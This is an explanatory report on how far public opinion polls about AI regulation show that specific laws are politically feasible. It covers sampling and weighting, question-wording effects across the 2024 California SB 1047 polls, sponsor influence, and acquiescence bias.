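# How reliable AI attitude surveys are as a guide to politically feasible policy

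## AI attitude surveys and the idea of political feasibility

An AI attitude survey is an opinion poll that records whether people use AI, whether it worries them and what they want governments to do about it. In recent American polls, large majorities favour regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, found that 68% of adults interviewed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Support for particular rules can be higher. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll by a commercial firm, reports 89% support for making AI companies publish their safety-test results. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a think tank that campaigns for regulation, likely voters chose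 mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. Pollsters call a whole-sample percentage for one question a topline. Net support is the share in favour minus the share against, which is 70 points in the institute's poll.

Campaigners for AI laws treat high support in polls as evidence that the laws can pass. That is a claim about political feasibility, meaning the chance that a specified proposal becomes law, and stays law, within a stated period. Sceptics object that saying yes to a pollster commits the respondent to nothing, and that few people will choose a candidate because of AI policy while prices and the economy trouble them more. A legislator can therefore disappoint a large majority that cares only mildly, at little risk, and attend to the smaller number of firms and organised groups that will act on the issue. Both sides can cite Navigator Research's *More Anxious than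 Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 66% want more regulation and 12% want less, but AI ranks behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress.

### How pollsters make an AI poll

Pollsters differ in whose opinions they measure. Annenberg interviews adult citizens, whether or not they vote. Fox News polls registered voters, and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported in May that 77% of them called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. The AI Policy Institute prefers likely voters, a group that depends on the pollster's guess about who will turn out. For political feasibility, this choice matters less than geography, because a legislator answers to one state or district, and a national sample of 1,000 contains on average about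 two people from each of the 435 House districts.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, recruits its American Trends Panel by mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file and asking the adult with the next birthday to join. It then surveys panel members online or by telephone. In February 2026 Pew invited 5,854 members to a survey on AI and 5,119 answered, a response rate of 87%. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology* that the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel, is 3%.

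People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often for rewards. SSRS, the survey firm that does the fieldwork for both Pew and Annenberg, warns that anyone with internet access can volunteer, and that AI-powered bots can take hundreds of surveys a day under false accounts. Opt-in panels are cheap and common. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found random samples in only 18% of the studies they could classify, most of them academic and none later than 2023.

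The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 study in which three random panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, answered the same questions. Compared with 28 figures from official sources, the average error was 2.6 points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who answer yes to everything. Among opt-in respondents, 8% said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% on the random panels. In another opt-in survey, Pew found that 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. On most AI questions, yes is the answer in favour of regulation, so careless respondents probably inflate support for it, but errors of this size are far too small to explain a 60-point lead. All three random panels overstated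 turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point, which suggests that people who care about politics are more likely to join random panels.

Pollsters then weight the answers. If people without a college degree make up too little of the sample, each of their answers counts for more, until the sample matches census figures on age, sex, race, education and so on. Weighting cannot correct for differences inside a group, such as a panel member who follows the news more closely than neighbours of the same age and schooling. It also makes the result less precise. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

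1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A simple random sample of 1,320 people, the size of Annenberg's survey, would have a margin of error of 2.7 points for an answer chosen by half of respondents, where the margin is widest. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, meaning that weighting raises the variance by two-thirds. This widens the margin by a factor of the square root of 1.67, to 3.5 points. The 1,320 interviews are about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample.

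The formula for the margin of error does not account for question wording. If a loaded sentence raises support by ten points, interviewing ten times as many people only measures the inflated figure more precisely. Gottfried and colleagues report a margin of 1.6 points and caution that wording can add error on top of sampling. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which had a margin of 4.2 points, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. It was quite sensible for respondents to answer differently, but support for the same ban differed by nineteen points. Rival sponsors got similarly distant answers about SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, largely because they described it differently.

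It therefore matters who pays for a poll. Pew and Annenberg choose their own questions and do not campaign for AI bills. Gallup is an established pollster that also works with partners, including the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national competitiveness. In their 2025 survey, 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Advocacy groups, consultancies and companies commission polls too, and Dreksler and colleagues note that firms and political groups generally keep theirs private. A sponsor can choose the question, publish only the welcome answers and write the headline. The evidence that funding distorts results comes mostly from medical research, so the size of the effect in AI polling is a guess. Still, independent polls also find large majorities, so advocates did not invent them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried,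 Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The figures to doubt are mainly the exact percentages that advocates quote for specific proposals.

### Why AI is a hard subject to poll

Some of GovAI's cautions apply to polling on any subject. Earlier questions affect the answers to later ones, and a single short question is a poor way to measure opinion on a complicated issue. Dreksler and colleagues add several problems specific to AI. The word covers chatbots, self-driving cars, facial recognition and hiring software, and even experts disagree about its boundaries, so two respondents who both want to "regulate AI" may have different technologies in mind. The technology also changes so quickly that a survey can be out of date within months. Research is scattered across disciplines, companies and think tanks,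 with few attempts to combine it. Pollsters also have no agreed, tested way of measuring attitudes to AI, so two polls that disagree may have measured different things.

People also answer questions they have not thought about. In a 2022 Ipsos poll cited in the GovAI review, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician who did not exist. The review also draws on AI SHARE, a database of AI surveys built by researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere, in which only 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option. Fewer people may have an opinion as questions get closer to legislation. In Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, about 1% gave no opinion on whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the two questions presented the "not sure" option.

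GovAI's last caution is the most relevant to feasibility. People who support a use of AI may not intend to use it themselves, and people who oppose it may not take any political action. Researchers have mostly asked about beliefs and judgements, which account for 88% of the questions in the database, while 7% concern behaviour.

### From an answer to a law

Political scientists have complained for half a century that "political feasibility" is a loose term. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, treated it as a probability attached to each policy option, which changes with the time allowed. He listed public opinion as one of several influences, along with the intentions of the main actors and the rules they work under. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, proposed instead that a policy is feasible if it satisfies every relevant constraint, including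 political ones, which makes feasibility a matter of yes or no. The definition used here follows Dror. It requires a specific proposal, rather than a general aim such as "regulating AI", and a stated period, because a bill with no chance this year may have a good one after an election or an accident.

Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, explains why majority public support may not be enough to pass a policy. A law needs a winning coalition in the body that votes on it, and outsiders can influence the result only through decision-makers whose votes could change it. A small group facing large, certain costs will often organise harder than a large public expecting small, widely spread benefits. Neither anger nor economic importance guarantees that a group will get its way. Norway's mainland energy-intensive industries won an exemption from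 the carbon tax, while the offshore oil sector, which mattered far more to the economy, had to accept a rising burden through the 1990s.

Between a respondent's answer and a statute there are roughly seven steps:

1. **Question.** A pollster compresses a proposal into a sentence or two. The bill may run to dozens of pages.
2. **Opinion.** The respondent answers, from a settled view or from one made up on the spot.
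3. **Priority.** The issue has to matter to that person beside prices, health care and everything else.
4. **Vote.** The candidates must differ on it, the voter must know that they do, and the difference must be enough to change a ballot.
5. **Legislator.** Members have to learn what their own constituents think, believe it, and expect to gain or lose by it.
6. **Veto point.** A committee chair, a Senate minority or a governor can stop a bill that most members support.
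7. **Statute.** The text that emerges from amendment, and then survives the courts and later legislatures, may only loosely resemble what the pollster described.

A survey's topline result is evidence about the second step. A bill can still pass when later steps are weak, since legislatures pass many laws that no pollster asked about, but those laws pass because of something other than public demand.

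### Polls as an argument to legislators

Some organisations openly use polls to influence legislators. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 founding statement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, describes a mission to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". The institute argued that politicians have an incentive to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters supports it, but acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics. It now describes itself as an independent research organisation and holds that policy "must reflect the will of the people". Its executive director also runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit.

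Survey figures can change when people use them in arguments. In the 2023 release, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In late 2026 the AI Policy Institute's home page gave 82% and 8%, with no date. The 82% is probably an error, since several of the neighbouring figures match the 2023 survey, but a legislator's aide would have no way of knowing that.

*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), an April memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, concludes from about two dozen polls, five of them from the AI Policy Institute, that politicians who side with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion". Agreement among so many pollsters is good evidence that a majority of voters supports a crackdown. The memo's opening summary goes further and says voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition".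 But when the institute's June poll let voters choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems, they chose the standards by 66% to 21%.

A poll's headline result is often taken to support three separate claims. The most modest is that most people say they favor a policy when asked. For more AI regulation in general, polls establish this about as well as polls can establish anything.

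A stronger claim is that support would survive a campaign against the proposal. The AI Policy Institute tried to test this in June by attaching counterarguments to its main questions, and mandatory standards still came out ahead. But respondents read those arguments for a few seconds, in a questionnaire commissioned by an advocate of regulation, whereas opponents in a real campaign choose their own words and repeat them for months. Annenberg's panel, in which 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer 2026, gives a rough idea of how firm opinion is. The share saying government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and among Republicans from 39% to 54%. Opinion on a concrete AI question can evidently move fast, in this case towards restriction. Party leaders have not yet pushed hard against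 restriction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* suggests that AI regulation divides Democrats and Republicans less than other issues partly because it is new and has no established party lines.

The most ambitious claim is that politicians who oppose AI regulation would lose votes. Public Citizen supports this with a January 2024 question on which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who backs regulating AI because the risks are so large. The question gives respondents a reason to favor one side and leaves out everything else that might affect their vote, so it measures agreement more than it predicts votes. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* is more relevant because it covers likely voters in places where a few thousand votes could remove an incumbent. In early 2026, 81% of those polled in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails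 to no regulation, as did 81% in eight states, but the poll does not show how many of them would change their vote to get guardrails.

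## How question wording moved support for California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required any company that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train an AI model to write a safety plan, take reasonable care in following it, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut the model down. According to the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill targeted very large harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack that did more than $500 million of damage. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Between May and September of that year, pollsters asked voters about the bill at least seven times and found support ranging from 28% to 78%.

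The seven polls asked about the same bill, mostly in one state and in a single summer, so the most likely reason their results differed is the description respondents read before answering. This comparison is a natural experiment, meaning nobody designed it as a test, and it is imperfect because the polls also differed in their samples and answer options.

Groups that wanted the bill did most of the polling. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports a May poll that The American Prospect traced to the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored the bill. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, hired YouGov for a September poll, reported in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute ran three polls of its own. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports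 the one from July, *Poll* reports the one from early August, and the Prospect reported the one from late August. In September the institute wrote a fourth questionnaire with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a sceptic of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision, and Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reports more opposition than support.

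| Poll and sponsor | Dates, 2024 | Sample | What respondents read | Support–oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, phone and online | Safety tests, catastrophic harms, "reasonable safeguards"; no objections | 77% support | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | Tests and liability; supporters' case, then opponents' | 59–20 | +39 |
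| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, online | Tests and liability for catastrophic harm | 65–25 | +40 |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, online | New agency, fines on "small startup companies", firms leaving; nothing on safety | 28–46 | −18 |
| AI Policy Institute, reported by The American Prospect | Late August | Californians | Tests and liability for catastrophic harm | 70% support | – |
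| Economic Security Project Action, by YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online | Almost the same text as in May | 78–12 (sign or reject: 80–20) | +66 (+60) |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, online | Audits, a state board, lawsuits; opponents' case, then supporters' | 62–25 | +37 |

### What respondents read

David Binder's firm asked about a proposal that would require companies "developing the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them before release. If the tests pointed to catastrophic harm, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. The question accurately described which companies the bill covered, but its examples of catastrophic harm were a disrupted financial system, a power grid shut down and biological weapons,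 which made an apparently neutral summary argue for the bill. The question didn't mention costs, audits or objections. Support rose from 77% to 82% after the firm told respondents more about the main provisions, which is unsurprising because the firm was the sponsor's pollster and chose what to tell them.

Four months later YouGov showed nearly the same paragraph to voters across the country and found 78% support. In between, AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill and eight of California's congressional Democrats had urged a veto, though few people outside California would have followed this. Still, two different electorates gave the same answer to nearly the same paragraph, so most respondents were probably reacting to the paragraph, and few already had a view of the bill.

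The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, publicised a different figure. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) leads with the follow-up question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. Respondents could answer "not sure" about the bill itself but not about the signature. The AI Policy Institute's July questionnaire, which the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces in full, asked Californians much the same question and let them say they were unsure. In that poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, so the missing option probably explains most of the gap between 52% and 80%.

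The AI Policy Institute's July question gave both sides' arguments. Respondents first read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read the supporters' case, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by the opponents' case that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Going last may help a side, and the institute gave that position to its opponents. But it also wrote their arguments, including the claim that supporters were "fear mongering". An opponent would have preferred to name a harm the bill would do rather than make that accusation.

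The institute's summary also made the bill sound milder than it was. In July the text still let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened, and it set up a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers. The institute told respondents about neither before asking their view of the bill. When it asked about eight provisions one by one, the new office had the least support, at 53%, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures. Only 13% opposed the office, but a third had no view.

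Amendments in mid-August replaced the office with a smaller board and limited most lawsuits to harm that had occurred or was imminent. Brookings notes that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the limit on lawsuits. Ten days before the amendments, 17% of the institute's respondents had agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted standards enforced beforehand. The amended bill was closer to the description the institute had used throughout, and support under that description had reached 70% by late August.

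Bold Decision, the Chamber's pollster, prepared the ground before it mentioned the bill. In the question just before, respondents read that California had long led the world in high technology and that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then said how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. Only after that did they read about SB 1047, in these terms:

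- **A state agency** "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill did create an office, but developers would have written the details of their own safety plans.
- **"Small startup companies"** facing tens of millions of dollars in fines. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from a covered model. A startup with very rich backers might have crossed those lines, but a small one could not have. The Prospect noted that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any model then known.
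- **"Orders from state bureaucrats"**, which companies would be fined for not implementing. Under the amended bill the attorney general would have had to sue, after actual or imminent harm, a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry practice.
- **Companies leaving** the state or the country and "taking investment and jobs away from California". This was the only argument in the question, and the last thing respondents read before answering.

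The question did not mention testing, safety or catastrophic harm. The Chamber's spokeswoman told the Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. That may explain the size of the fines, but not who was supposed to pay them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the poll "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber's question is a clear example of a push-style question, which gives arguments for one side before asking for an opinion. David Binder's question also leaned, in the other direction, but its facts were sound.

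### The 57-point gap

In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it, for net support of +39. In the Chamber's poll, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it, for net support of −18, which is 57 points lower. Support was 31 points lower in the Chamber's poll and opposition was 26 points higher. The share with no view either way hardly differed, with 22% "not sure" in the AI Policy Institute's poll and 26% "neutral" in the Chamber's.

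Some of the 58-point gap between the institute's early August poll and the Chamber's has nothing to do with wording. Given the margins that the pollsters reported, sampling error could account for about ten points in either direction. The institute interviewed Californians from web panels and Bold Decision interviewed likely voters, also online, which might add a few more. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because the institute's poll finished four days before the Chamber's began and both asked about the same version of the bill. That leaves perhaps 40 points or more for what respondents read, including the question about jobs and leadership that came just before. The two most one-sided descriptions, YouGov's and the Chamber's, produced results 84 points apart, although YouGov's sample was national.

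Respondents were in effect judging two different bills, so the gap in support does not show that voters are fickle. Someone who believes that a bill fines small startups for disobeying officials has a decent reason to oppose it, and someone who believes that it stops companies from releasing a weapon-making system has a decent reason to support it. The gap does show that very few respondents knew enough about the real bill to resist either description. This seriously weakens the favourable polls as evidence of political feasibility, because opponents in a real campaign can spread the Chamber's version as easily as a pollster can put it in a question.

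The polls also differed on who should regulate. Bold Decision asked whether AI safety policy was best handled at federal or state level, and 51% chose federal against 25% for state. In the joint poll with Ball, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules, to avoid a confusing patchwork. The state option was therefore 26 points behind in the Chamber's poll and 13 points ahead in the joint poll. Much of the reversal probably comes from the joint poll's mention of an inactive Congress, which many respondents would have thought realistic.

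### Adding arguments and names

The joint poll is the best evidence on SB 1047, because a critic of AI regulation helped to write it. Colson, the institute's director, and Ball included mundane details that other polls friendly to the bill left out, such as audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and civil lawsuits. The poll first gave the critics' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The supporters' argument came last and was again about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

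Net support was +37, compared with +39 in July. Mentioning the bureaucracy, swapping the order of the two sides and having a sceptic help write the question had barely reduced support. One possible objection is that the critics' argument was too abstract. It raised concentrated power in the AI industry, which is a serious worry, but the question did not mention lost jobs, which are easier to grasp.

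Later in the same questionnaire, Colson and Ball asked people which side's arguments they agreed with more, and then which group of named people and organisations they sided with.

| Question in the joint poll | For | Against | Neither | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 | 25 | 13 | +37 |
| Agree more with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54 | 28 | 18 | +26 |
| Side with named supporters or named critics | 48 | 33 | 19 | +15 |

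The questions in the table measure different things, so the differences between them don't show how far support falls once a campaign starts. A voter can support a bill and still find its opponents' arguments stronger, particularly when those arguments now include some that were missing earlier (that laws should deal with present harms, or that long-term risks are a national matter). The last question also partly measures what people think of the named supporters (Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and a large trade union) and critics (Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor). Every respondent answered all the questions in turn, so no group saw the names without first seeing the arguments. A pure wording test would have given random thirds of the sample one version each.

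Some of the fall would probably have happened without any new arguments or names. In July, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 47% later said their legislators should vote for it. Between the two questions, they had only judged the bill's provisions one by one and reread the same two sets of arguments. Almost all of the lost support moved to "not sure", so net support fell only from +39 to +32. In the joint poll, by contrast, opposition grew as well, by eight points.

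The figures by party suggest why. Support among Democrats went from 68% to 61% to 50% across the three questions, while support among Republicans went from 53% to 46% to 47%. When the third question named Pelosi as a critic and Musk as a supporter, Democratic support fell eleven points and Republican support barely changed. Party subsamples of a thousand-person poll are small, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. But it fits the Annenberg researchers' observation that AI has no settled party lines yet, and it gives a rough idea of how much party leaders could shift support if they chose sides.

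### Controlled tests of leading questions

None of the sponsors of SB 1047 polls reported giving random halves of a sample different descriptions of the bill, so evidence on the effect of wording alone has to come from split-sample experiments on other subjects.

YouGov ran one in Britain about the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that few people there have strong views on. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random:

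- Asked whether the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", 38% agreed and 41% disagreed, which puts net support for leaving at −3.
- Asked whether it should remain so that everyone can enjoy legal protection of their rights, 61% agreed and 21% disagreed, which makes −40.
- Asked neutrally whether the UK should withdraw or stay, 20% chose withdrawal and 48% chose staying, which makes −28.

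One subordinate clause on each side was enough to produce a 37-point gap, and randomisation rules out other explanations. Bold Decision used several sentences, some of them misleading, after a warm-up about jobs, so a larger effect for SB 1047 is plausible. YouGov thinks wording matters most where people have weak prior opinions. A companion experiment on British help for Ukraine, a better-known subject, tested agree/disagree formats and changed answers by only five to seven points.

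The British result was also lopsided. Compared with the neutral question, wording that pushed towards leaving, the minority view, moved net support by 25 points, while wording that pushed towards staying moved it by 12. SB 1047 shows a similar pattern if the two-sided July poll is the baseline. The sponsors' one-sided text in September added 27 points, and the Chamber's took away 57. The match in proportions may be a coincidence, but there is reason to expect something like it, because fewer people are left to persuade of a view that most already hold. If a poll shows 60% support for an AI bill, hostile wording can therefore lower that figure more than friendly wording can raise it.

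An experiment on attitudes to AI found an effect in the same direction. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,142 Americans read either a favourable or an unfavourable account of AI's effect on the environment. The favourable account lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising it. The experiment varied what participants read before the policy questions, not the questions themselves, so it is a closer parallel to Bold Decision's opening about investment and jobs than to its description of the bill. It supports the direction of the effect in the Chamber's poll but is weak evidence of its size, because participants were not judging a safety law.

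### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Even a balanced question can leave respondents to decide what it is about. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025 that seemed to contradict each other. Pew found 50% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and 10% more excited than concerned. Ipsos found them almost evenly split, with 42% seeing more benefits than drawbacks and 41% disagreeing. Pew had asked about feelings towards AI in general, while Ipsos had asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which brings to mind things people can buy or use. Both polls can be right, because people can worry about where a technology is heading and still find its current products useful.

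In October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults and had an AI interviewer ask each of them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some of a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. The sharper division was between people who considered only their own lives and those who also considered society, including jobs, privacy and who gets the profits. Among those who considered only their own lives, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

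Second Raven concludes that what respondents were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviews cannot establish this, because respondents explained their answers after giving them, and someone who dislikes AI may cite job losses to justify an answer they had already chosen. The replication also found 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, whereas Ipsos had reported a near-tie for the same statement. So differences between samples or answer options can matter as much as differences in meaning, even when the wording is identical.

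Opinions about AI making decisions raise a similar problem. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), based on two survey waves, suggests that people who worry about AI decisions may be imagining a general, autonomous intelligence, when the systems in use are ordinary statistical models. It recommends that researchers vary the definition of AI they give participants. In the SB 1047 polls, the question wording shaped what respondents imagined. Respondents who had just read about biological weapons were thinking about a very different kind of AI company from those who had just read about small startups. A general question about "regulating AI" leaves each respondent to decide what kind of company it means.

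### Support when voters read both sides

An October 2024 opinion article in The Guardian defending SB 1047 argued that the bill had strong majorities in six statewide polls that presented arguments for and against it, and that support rose over time. The article conceded that groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for the polls, but said 62% were still in favour when a sceptic helped write the questions.

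The reply is right about the direction of opinion. In July, supporters outnumbered opponents on all three of the joint poll's questions about the bill. The only known wording that put opponents ahead left out the bill's purpose and misdescribed its targets. Later polls on other proposals also found more support than opposition. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, presented 1,202 adults with five arguments for and five against making AI systems pass tests before use in areas such as lending, hiring and health care. According to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts from both sides had checked that the arguments were the strongest available. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing. The most persuasive, which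 respondents read last, was that officials would build their own biases into the tests. Respondents still favoured the proposal by 79% to 20%.

That is probably the fairest poll on AI regulation so far, although it has flaws. Its introduction flattered the proposal by comparing the tests to those for new drugs, and the supporters' arguments repeated the comparison. Respondents gave their view only at the end, so the poll did not measure how much the opposing arguments reduced support. They could favour or oppose the proposal but had no "not sure" option. The scale just before that question gives a more cautious figure, with 70% placing the proposal above the midpoint, which the pollsters had labelled "just tolerable", and 15% placing it exactly there.

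Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), based on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, found a preference for rules even when the question stated that America might lose its lead over China. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation, and opposition never exceeded 24%. The questions covered partly different policies, so the 19-point range reflects differences in policy as well as wording.

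The reply is weaker on the size of the majority. A rule that counts only two-sided questions must also exclude David Binder's 77% and YouGov's 80%, which the *Guardian* article cites alongside the balanced polls. The remaining polls put net support between +15 and about +40. The rise over time is also doubtful. Between July and early August, support rose six points and opposition rose five, so net support barely moved and the main change was that fewer people said they were unsure. The further five-point rise in support, to 70% in late August, is within sampling error. The full eleven-point rise since July is larger than chance alone would explain, but two weeks later the joint poll, which described the bill more fully, found 62% support.

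It also matters who wrote the opposing case. Ball was the only opponent with any say in how the friendly polls presented the case against SB 1047, and Ball's objection about open-source AI is not the one the Chamber thought would win. The July question did mention companies leaving California. But no pollster ran a split-sample test that combined an accurate account of the bill with the Chamber's argument about lost jobs and investment. A legislator under pressure from the Chamber would have needed that result most.

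## Why it is easy to say yes: acquiescence, unformed opinions and missing costs

A pollster can describe an AI bill accurately, give both sides' best arguments and still record more support than the bill really has. Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, some have no opinion until they are asked and then make one up, and almost everyone answers without having to give anything up. These effects inflate measured support for good and bad proposals alike, and they help explain why a poll that tests a dozen AI policies can find a majority for nearly all of them.

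### Agreeing with any statement

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement, or answer yes to a question, regardless of its content. Psychologists have attributed it to personality, to deference towards the person asking, and to a rule of thumb people use when they don't know the answer. In AI polls, the rule of thumb is probably the most important of the three, because few respondents know what a safety audit or a pre-release review would involve.

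A pollster can measure the bias by reversing the statement. A random half of the sample reads that the government should require safety tests for powerful AI models, and the other half reads that it should not. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and that among everyone else a share *p* really supports the tests. The two versions then get these shares of agreement:

- **Statement:** a + (1 − a) × p
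- **Opposite:** a + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + *a*, so *a*, the share of respondents who agree with anything, is their sum minus 1. In an invented example, 74% agree that the government should require tests and 46% agree that it should not. The sum is 120%, so *a* is 20%. Removing those respondents leaves 54 points of support among the other 80% of the sample. Support within that group, *p*, is 54/80, or 67.5%, which is 6.5 points lower than the topline of 74%.

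If a share *u* of respondents answers "not sure" to either version, the sum in the formula falls to 1 + a − u, and the pollster has to add *u* back. The formula also works only if the two statements are real opposites. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found in June 2026 that 69.5% agreed with a statement about AI's harmful outcomes and 51.7% with one about its valuable outcomes. Those shares add up to 121%, but this doesn't show that 21% of Americans agree with anything, because a sensible person can expect both harmful and valuable outcomes. The survey's statements about AI making life better (45.4%) and making life worse (34.9%) are much closer to opposites, and agreement with them adds up to only 80%, so many people must have taken a middle answer.

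Two political scientists ran a large reversed-statement test on conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts. They asked people in the United States and China 53 questions, randomly assigning each respondent to see the original or the reversed version. The original wording produced a higher estimate of belief on all but one question. In one of the largest gaps, 64% endorsed the statement that the FBI director had told Congress about new Hillary Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the bias.

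One of their questions resembles a policy question because it was about what people should do. In response, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result of an election they narrowly lose, while 52% disagreed with the reversed statement, that candidates need not accept it. Some of that 28-point gap may come from people being confused by the double negative. To correct for automatic agreement, the researchers assume that it shifts the two results by equal amounts in opposite directions, which puts the true figure halfway between them, at 66%. The same method gives 64% for the invented example, a little below the 67.5% from the formula.

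The test also seemed to confirm an old finding that less educated people agree more readily, but a second team found a coding error. In one survey, 14 of the 2,055 respondents had picked "none of the above" for education. The panel company stored that answer as −3105, and the analysis treated it as a real level of schooling. Without those 14 people, the relationship reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees looked the most prone to agree. The original researchers issued a correction.

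The second team doubted the new result too, and repeated the experiment on two panels in August 2025. One sample of 2,193 people came from Cint, the online marketplace that had taken over Lucid, the source of the original respondents. The other, of 3,036 people, came from Bovitz, a more carefully managed panel whose records let the team check respondents' stated education. On Cint the average gap between the versions was 12 points, compared with 15 in the original data, and postgraduates again seemed most prone to agree. On Bovitz the gap was 5 points and education made no difference. The most likely explanation is that some people on cheap panels both invent a degree and click "true" without reading. Attention checks caught only some of them, since the pattern persisted on Cint even among respondents who had passed every check.

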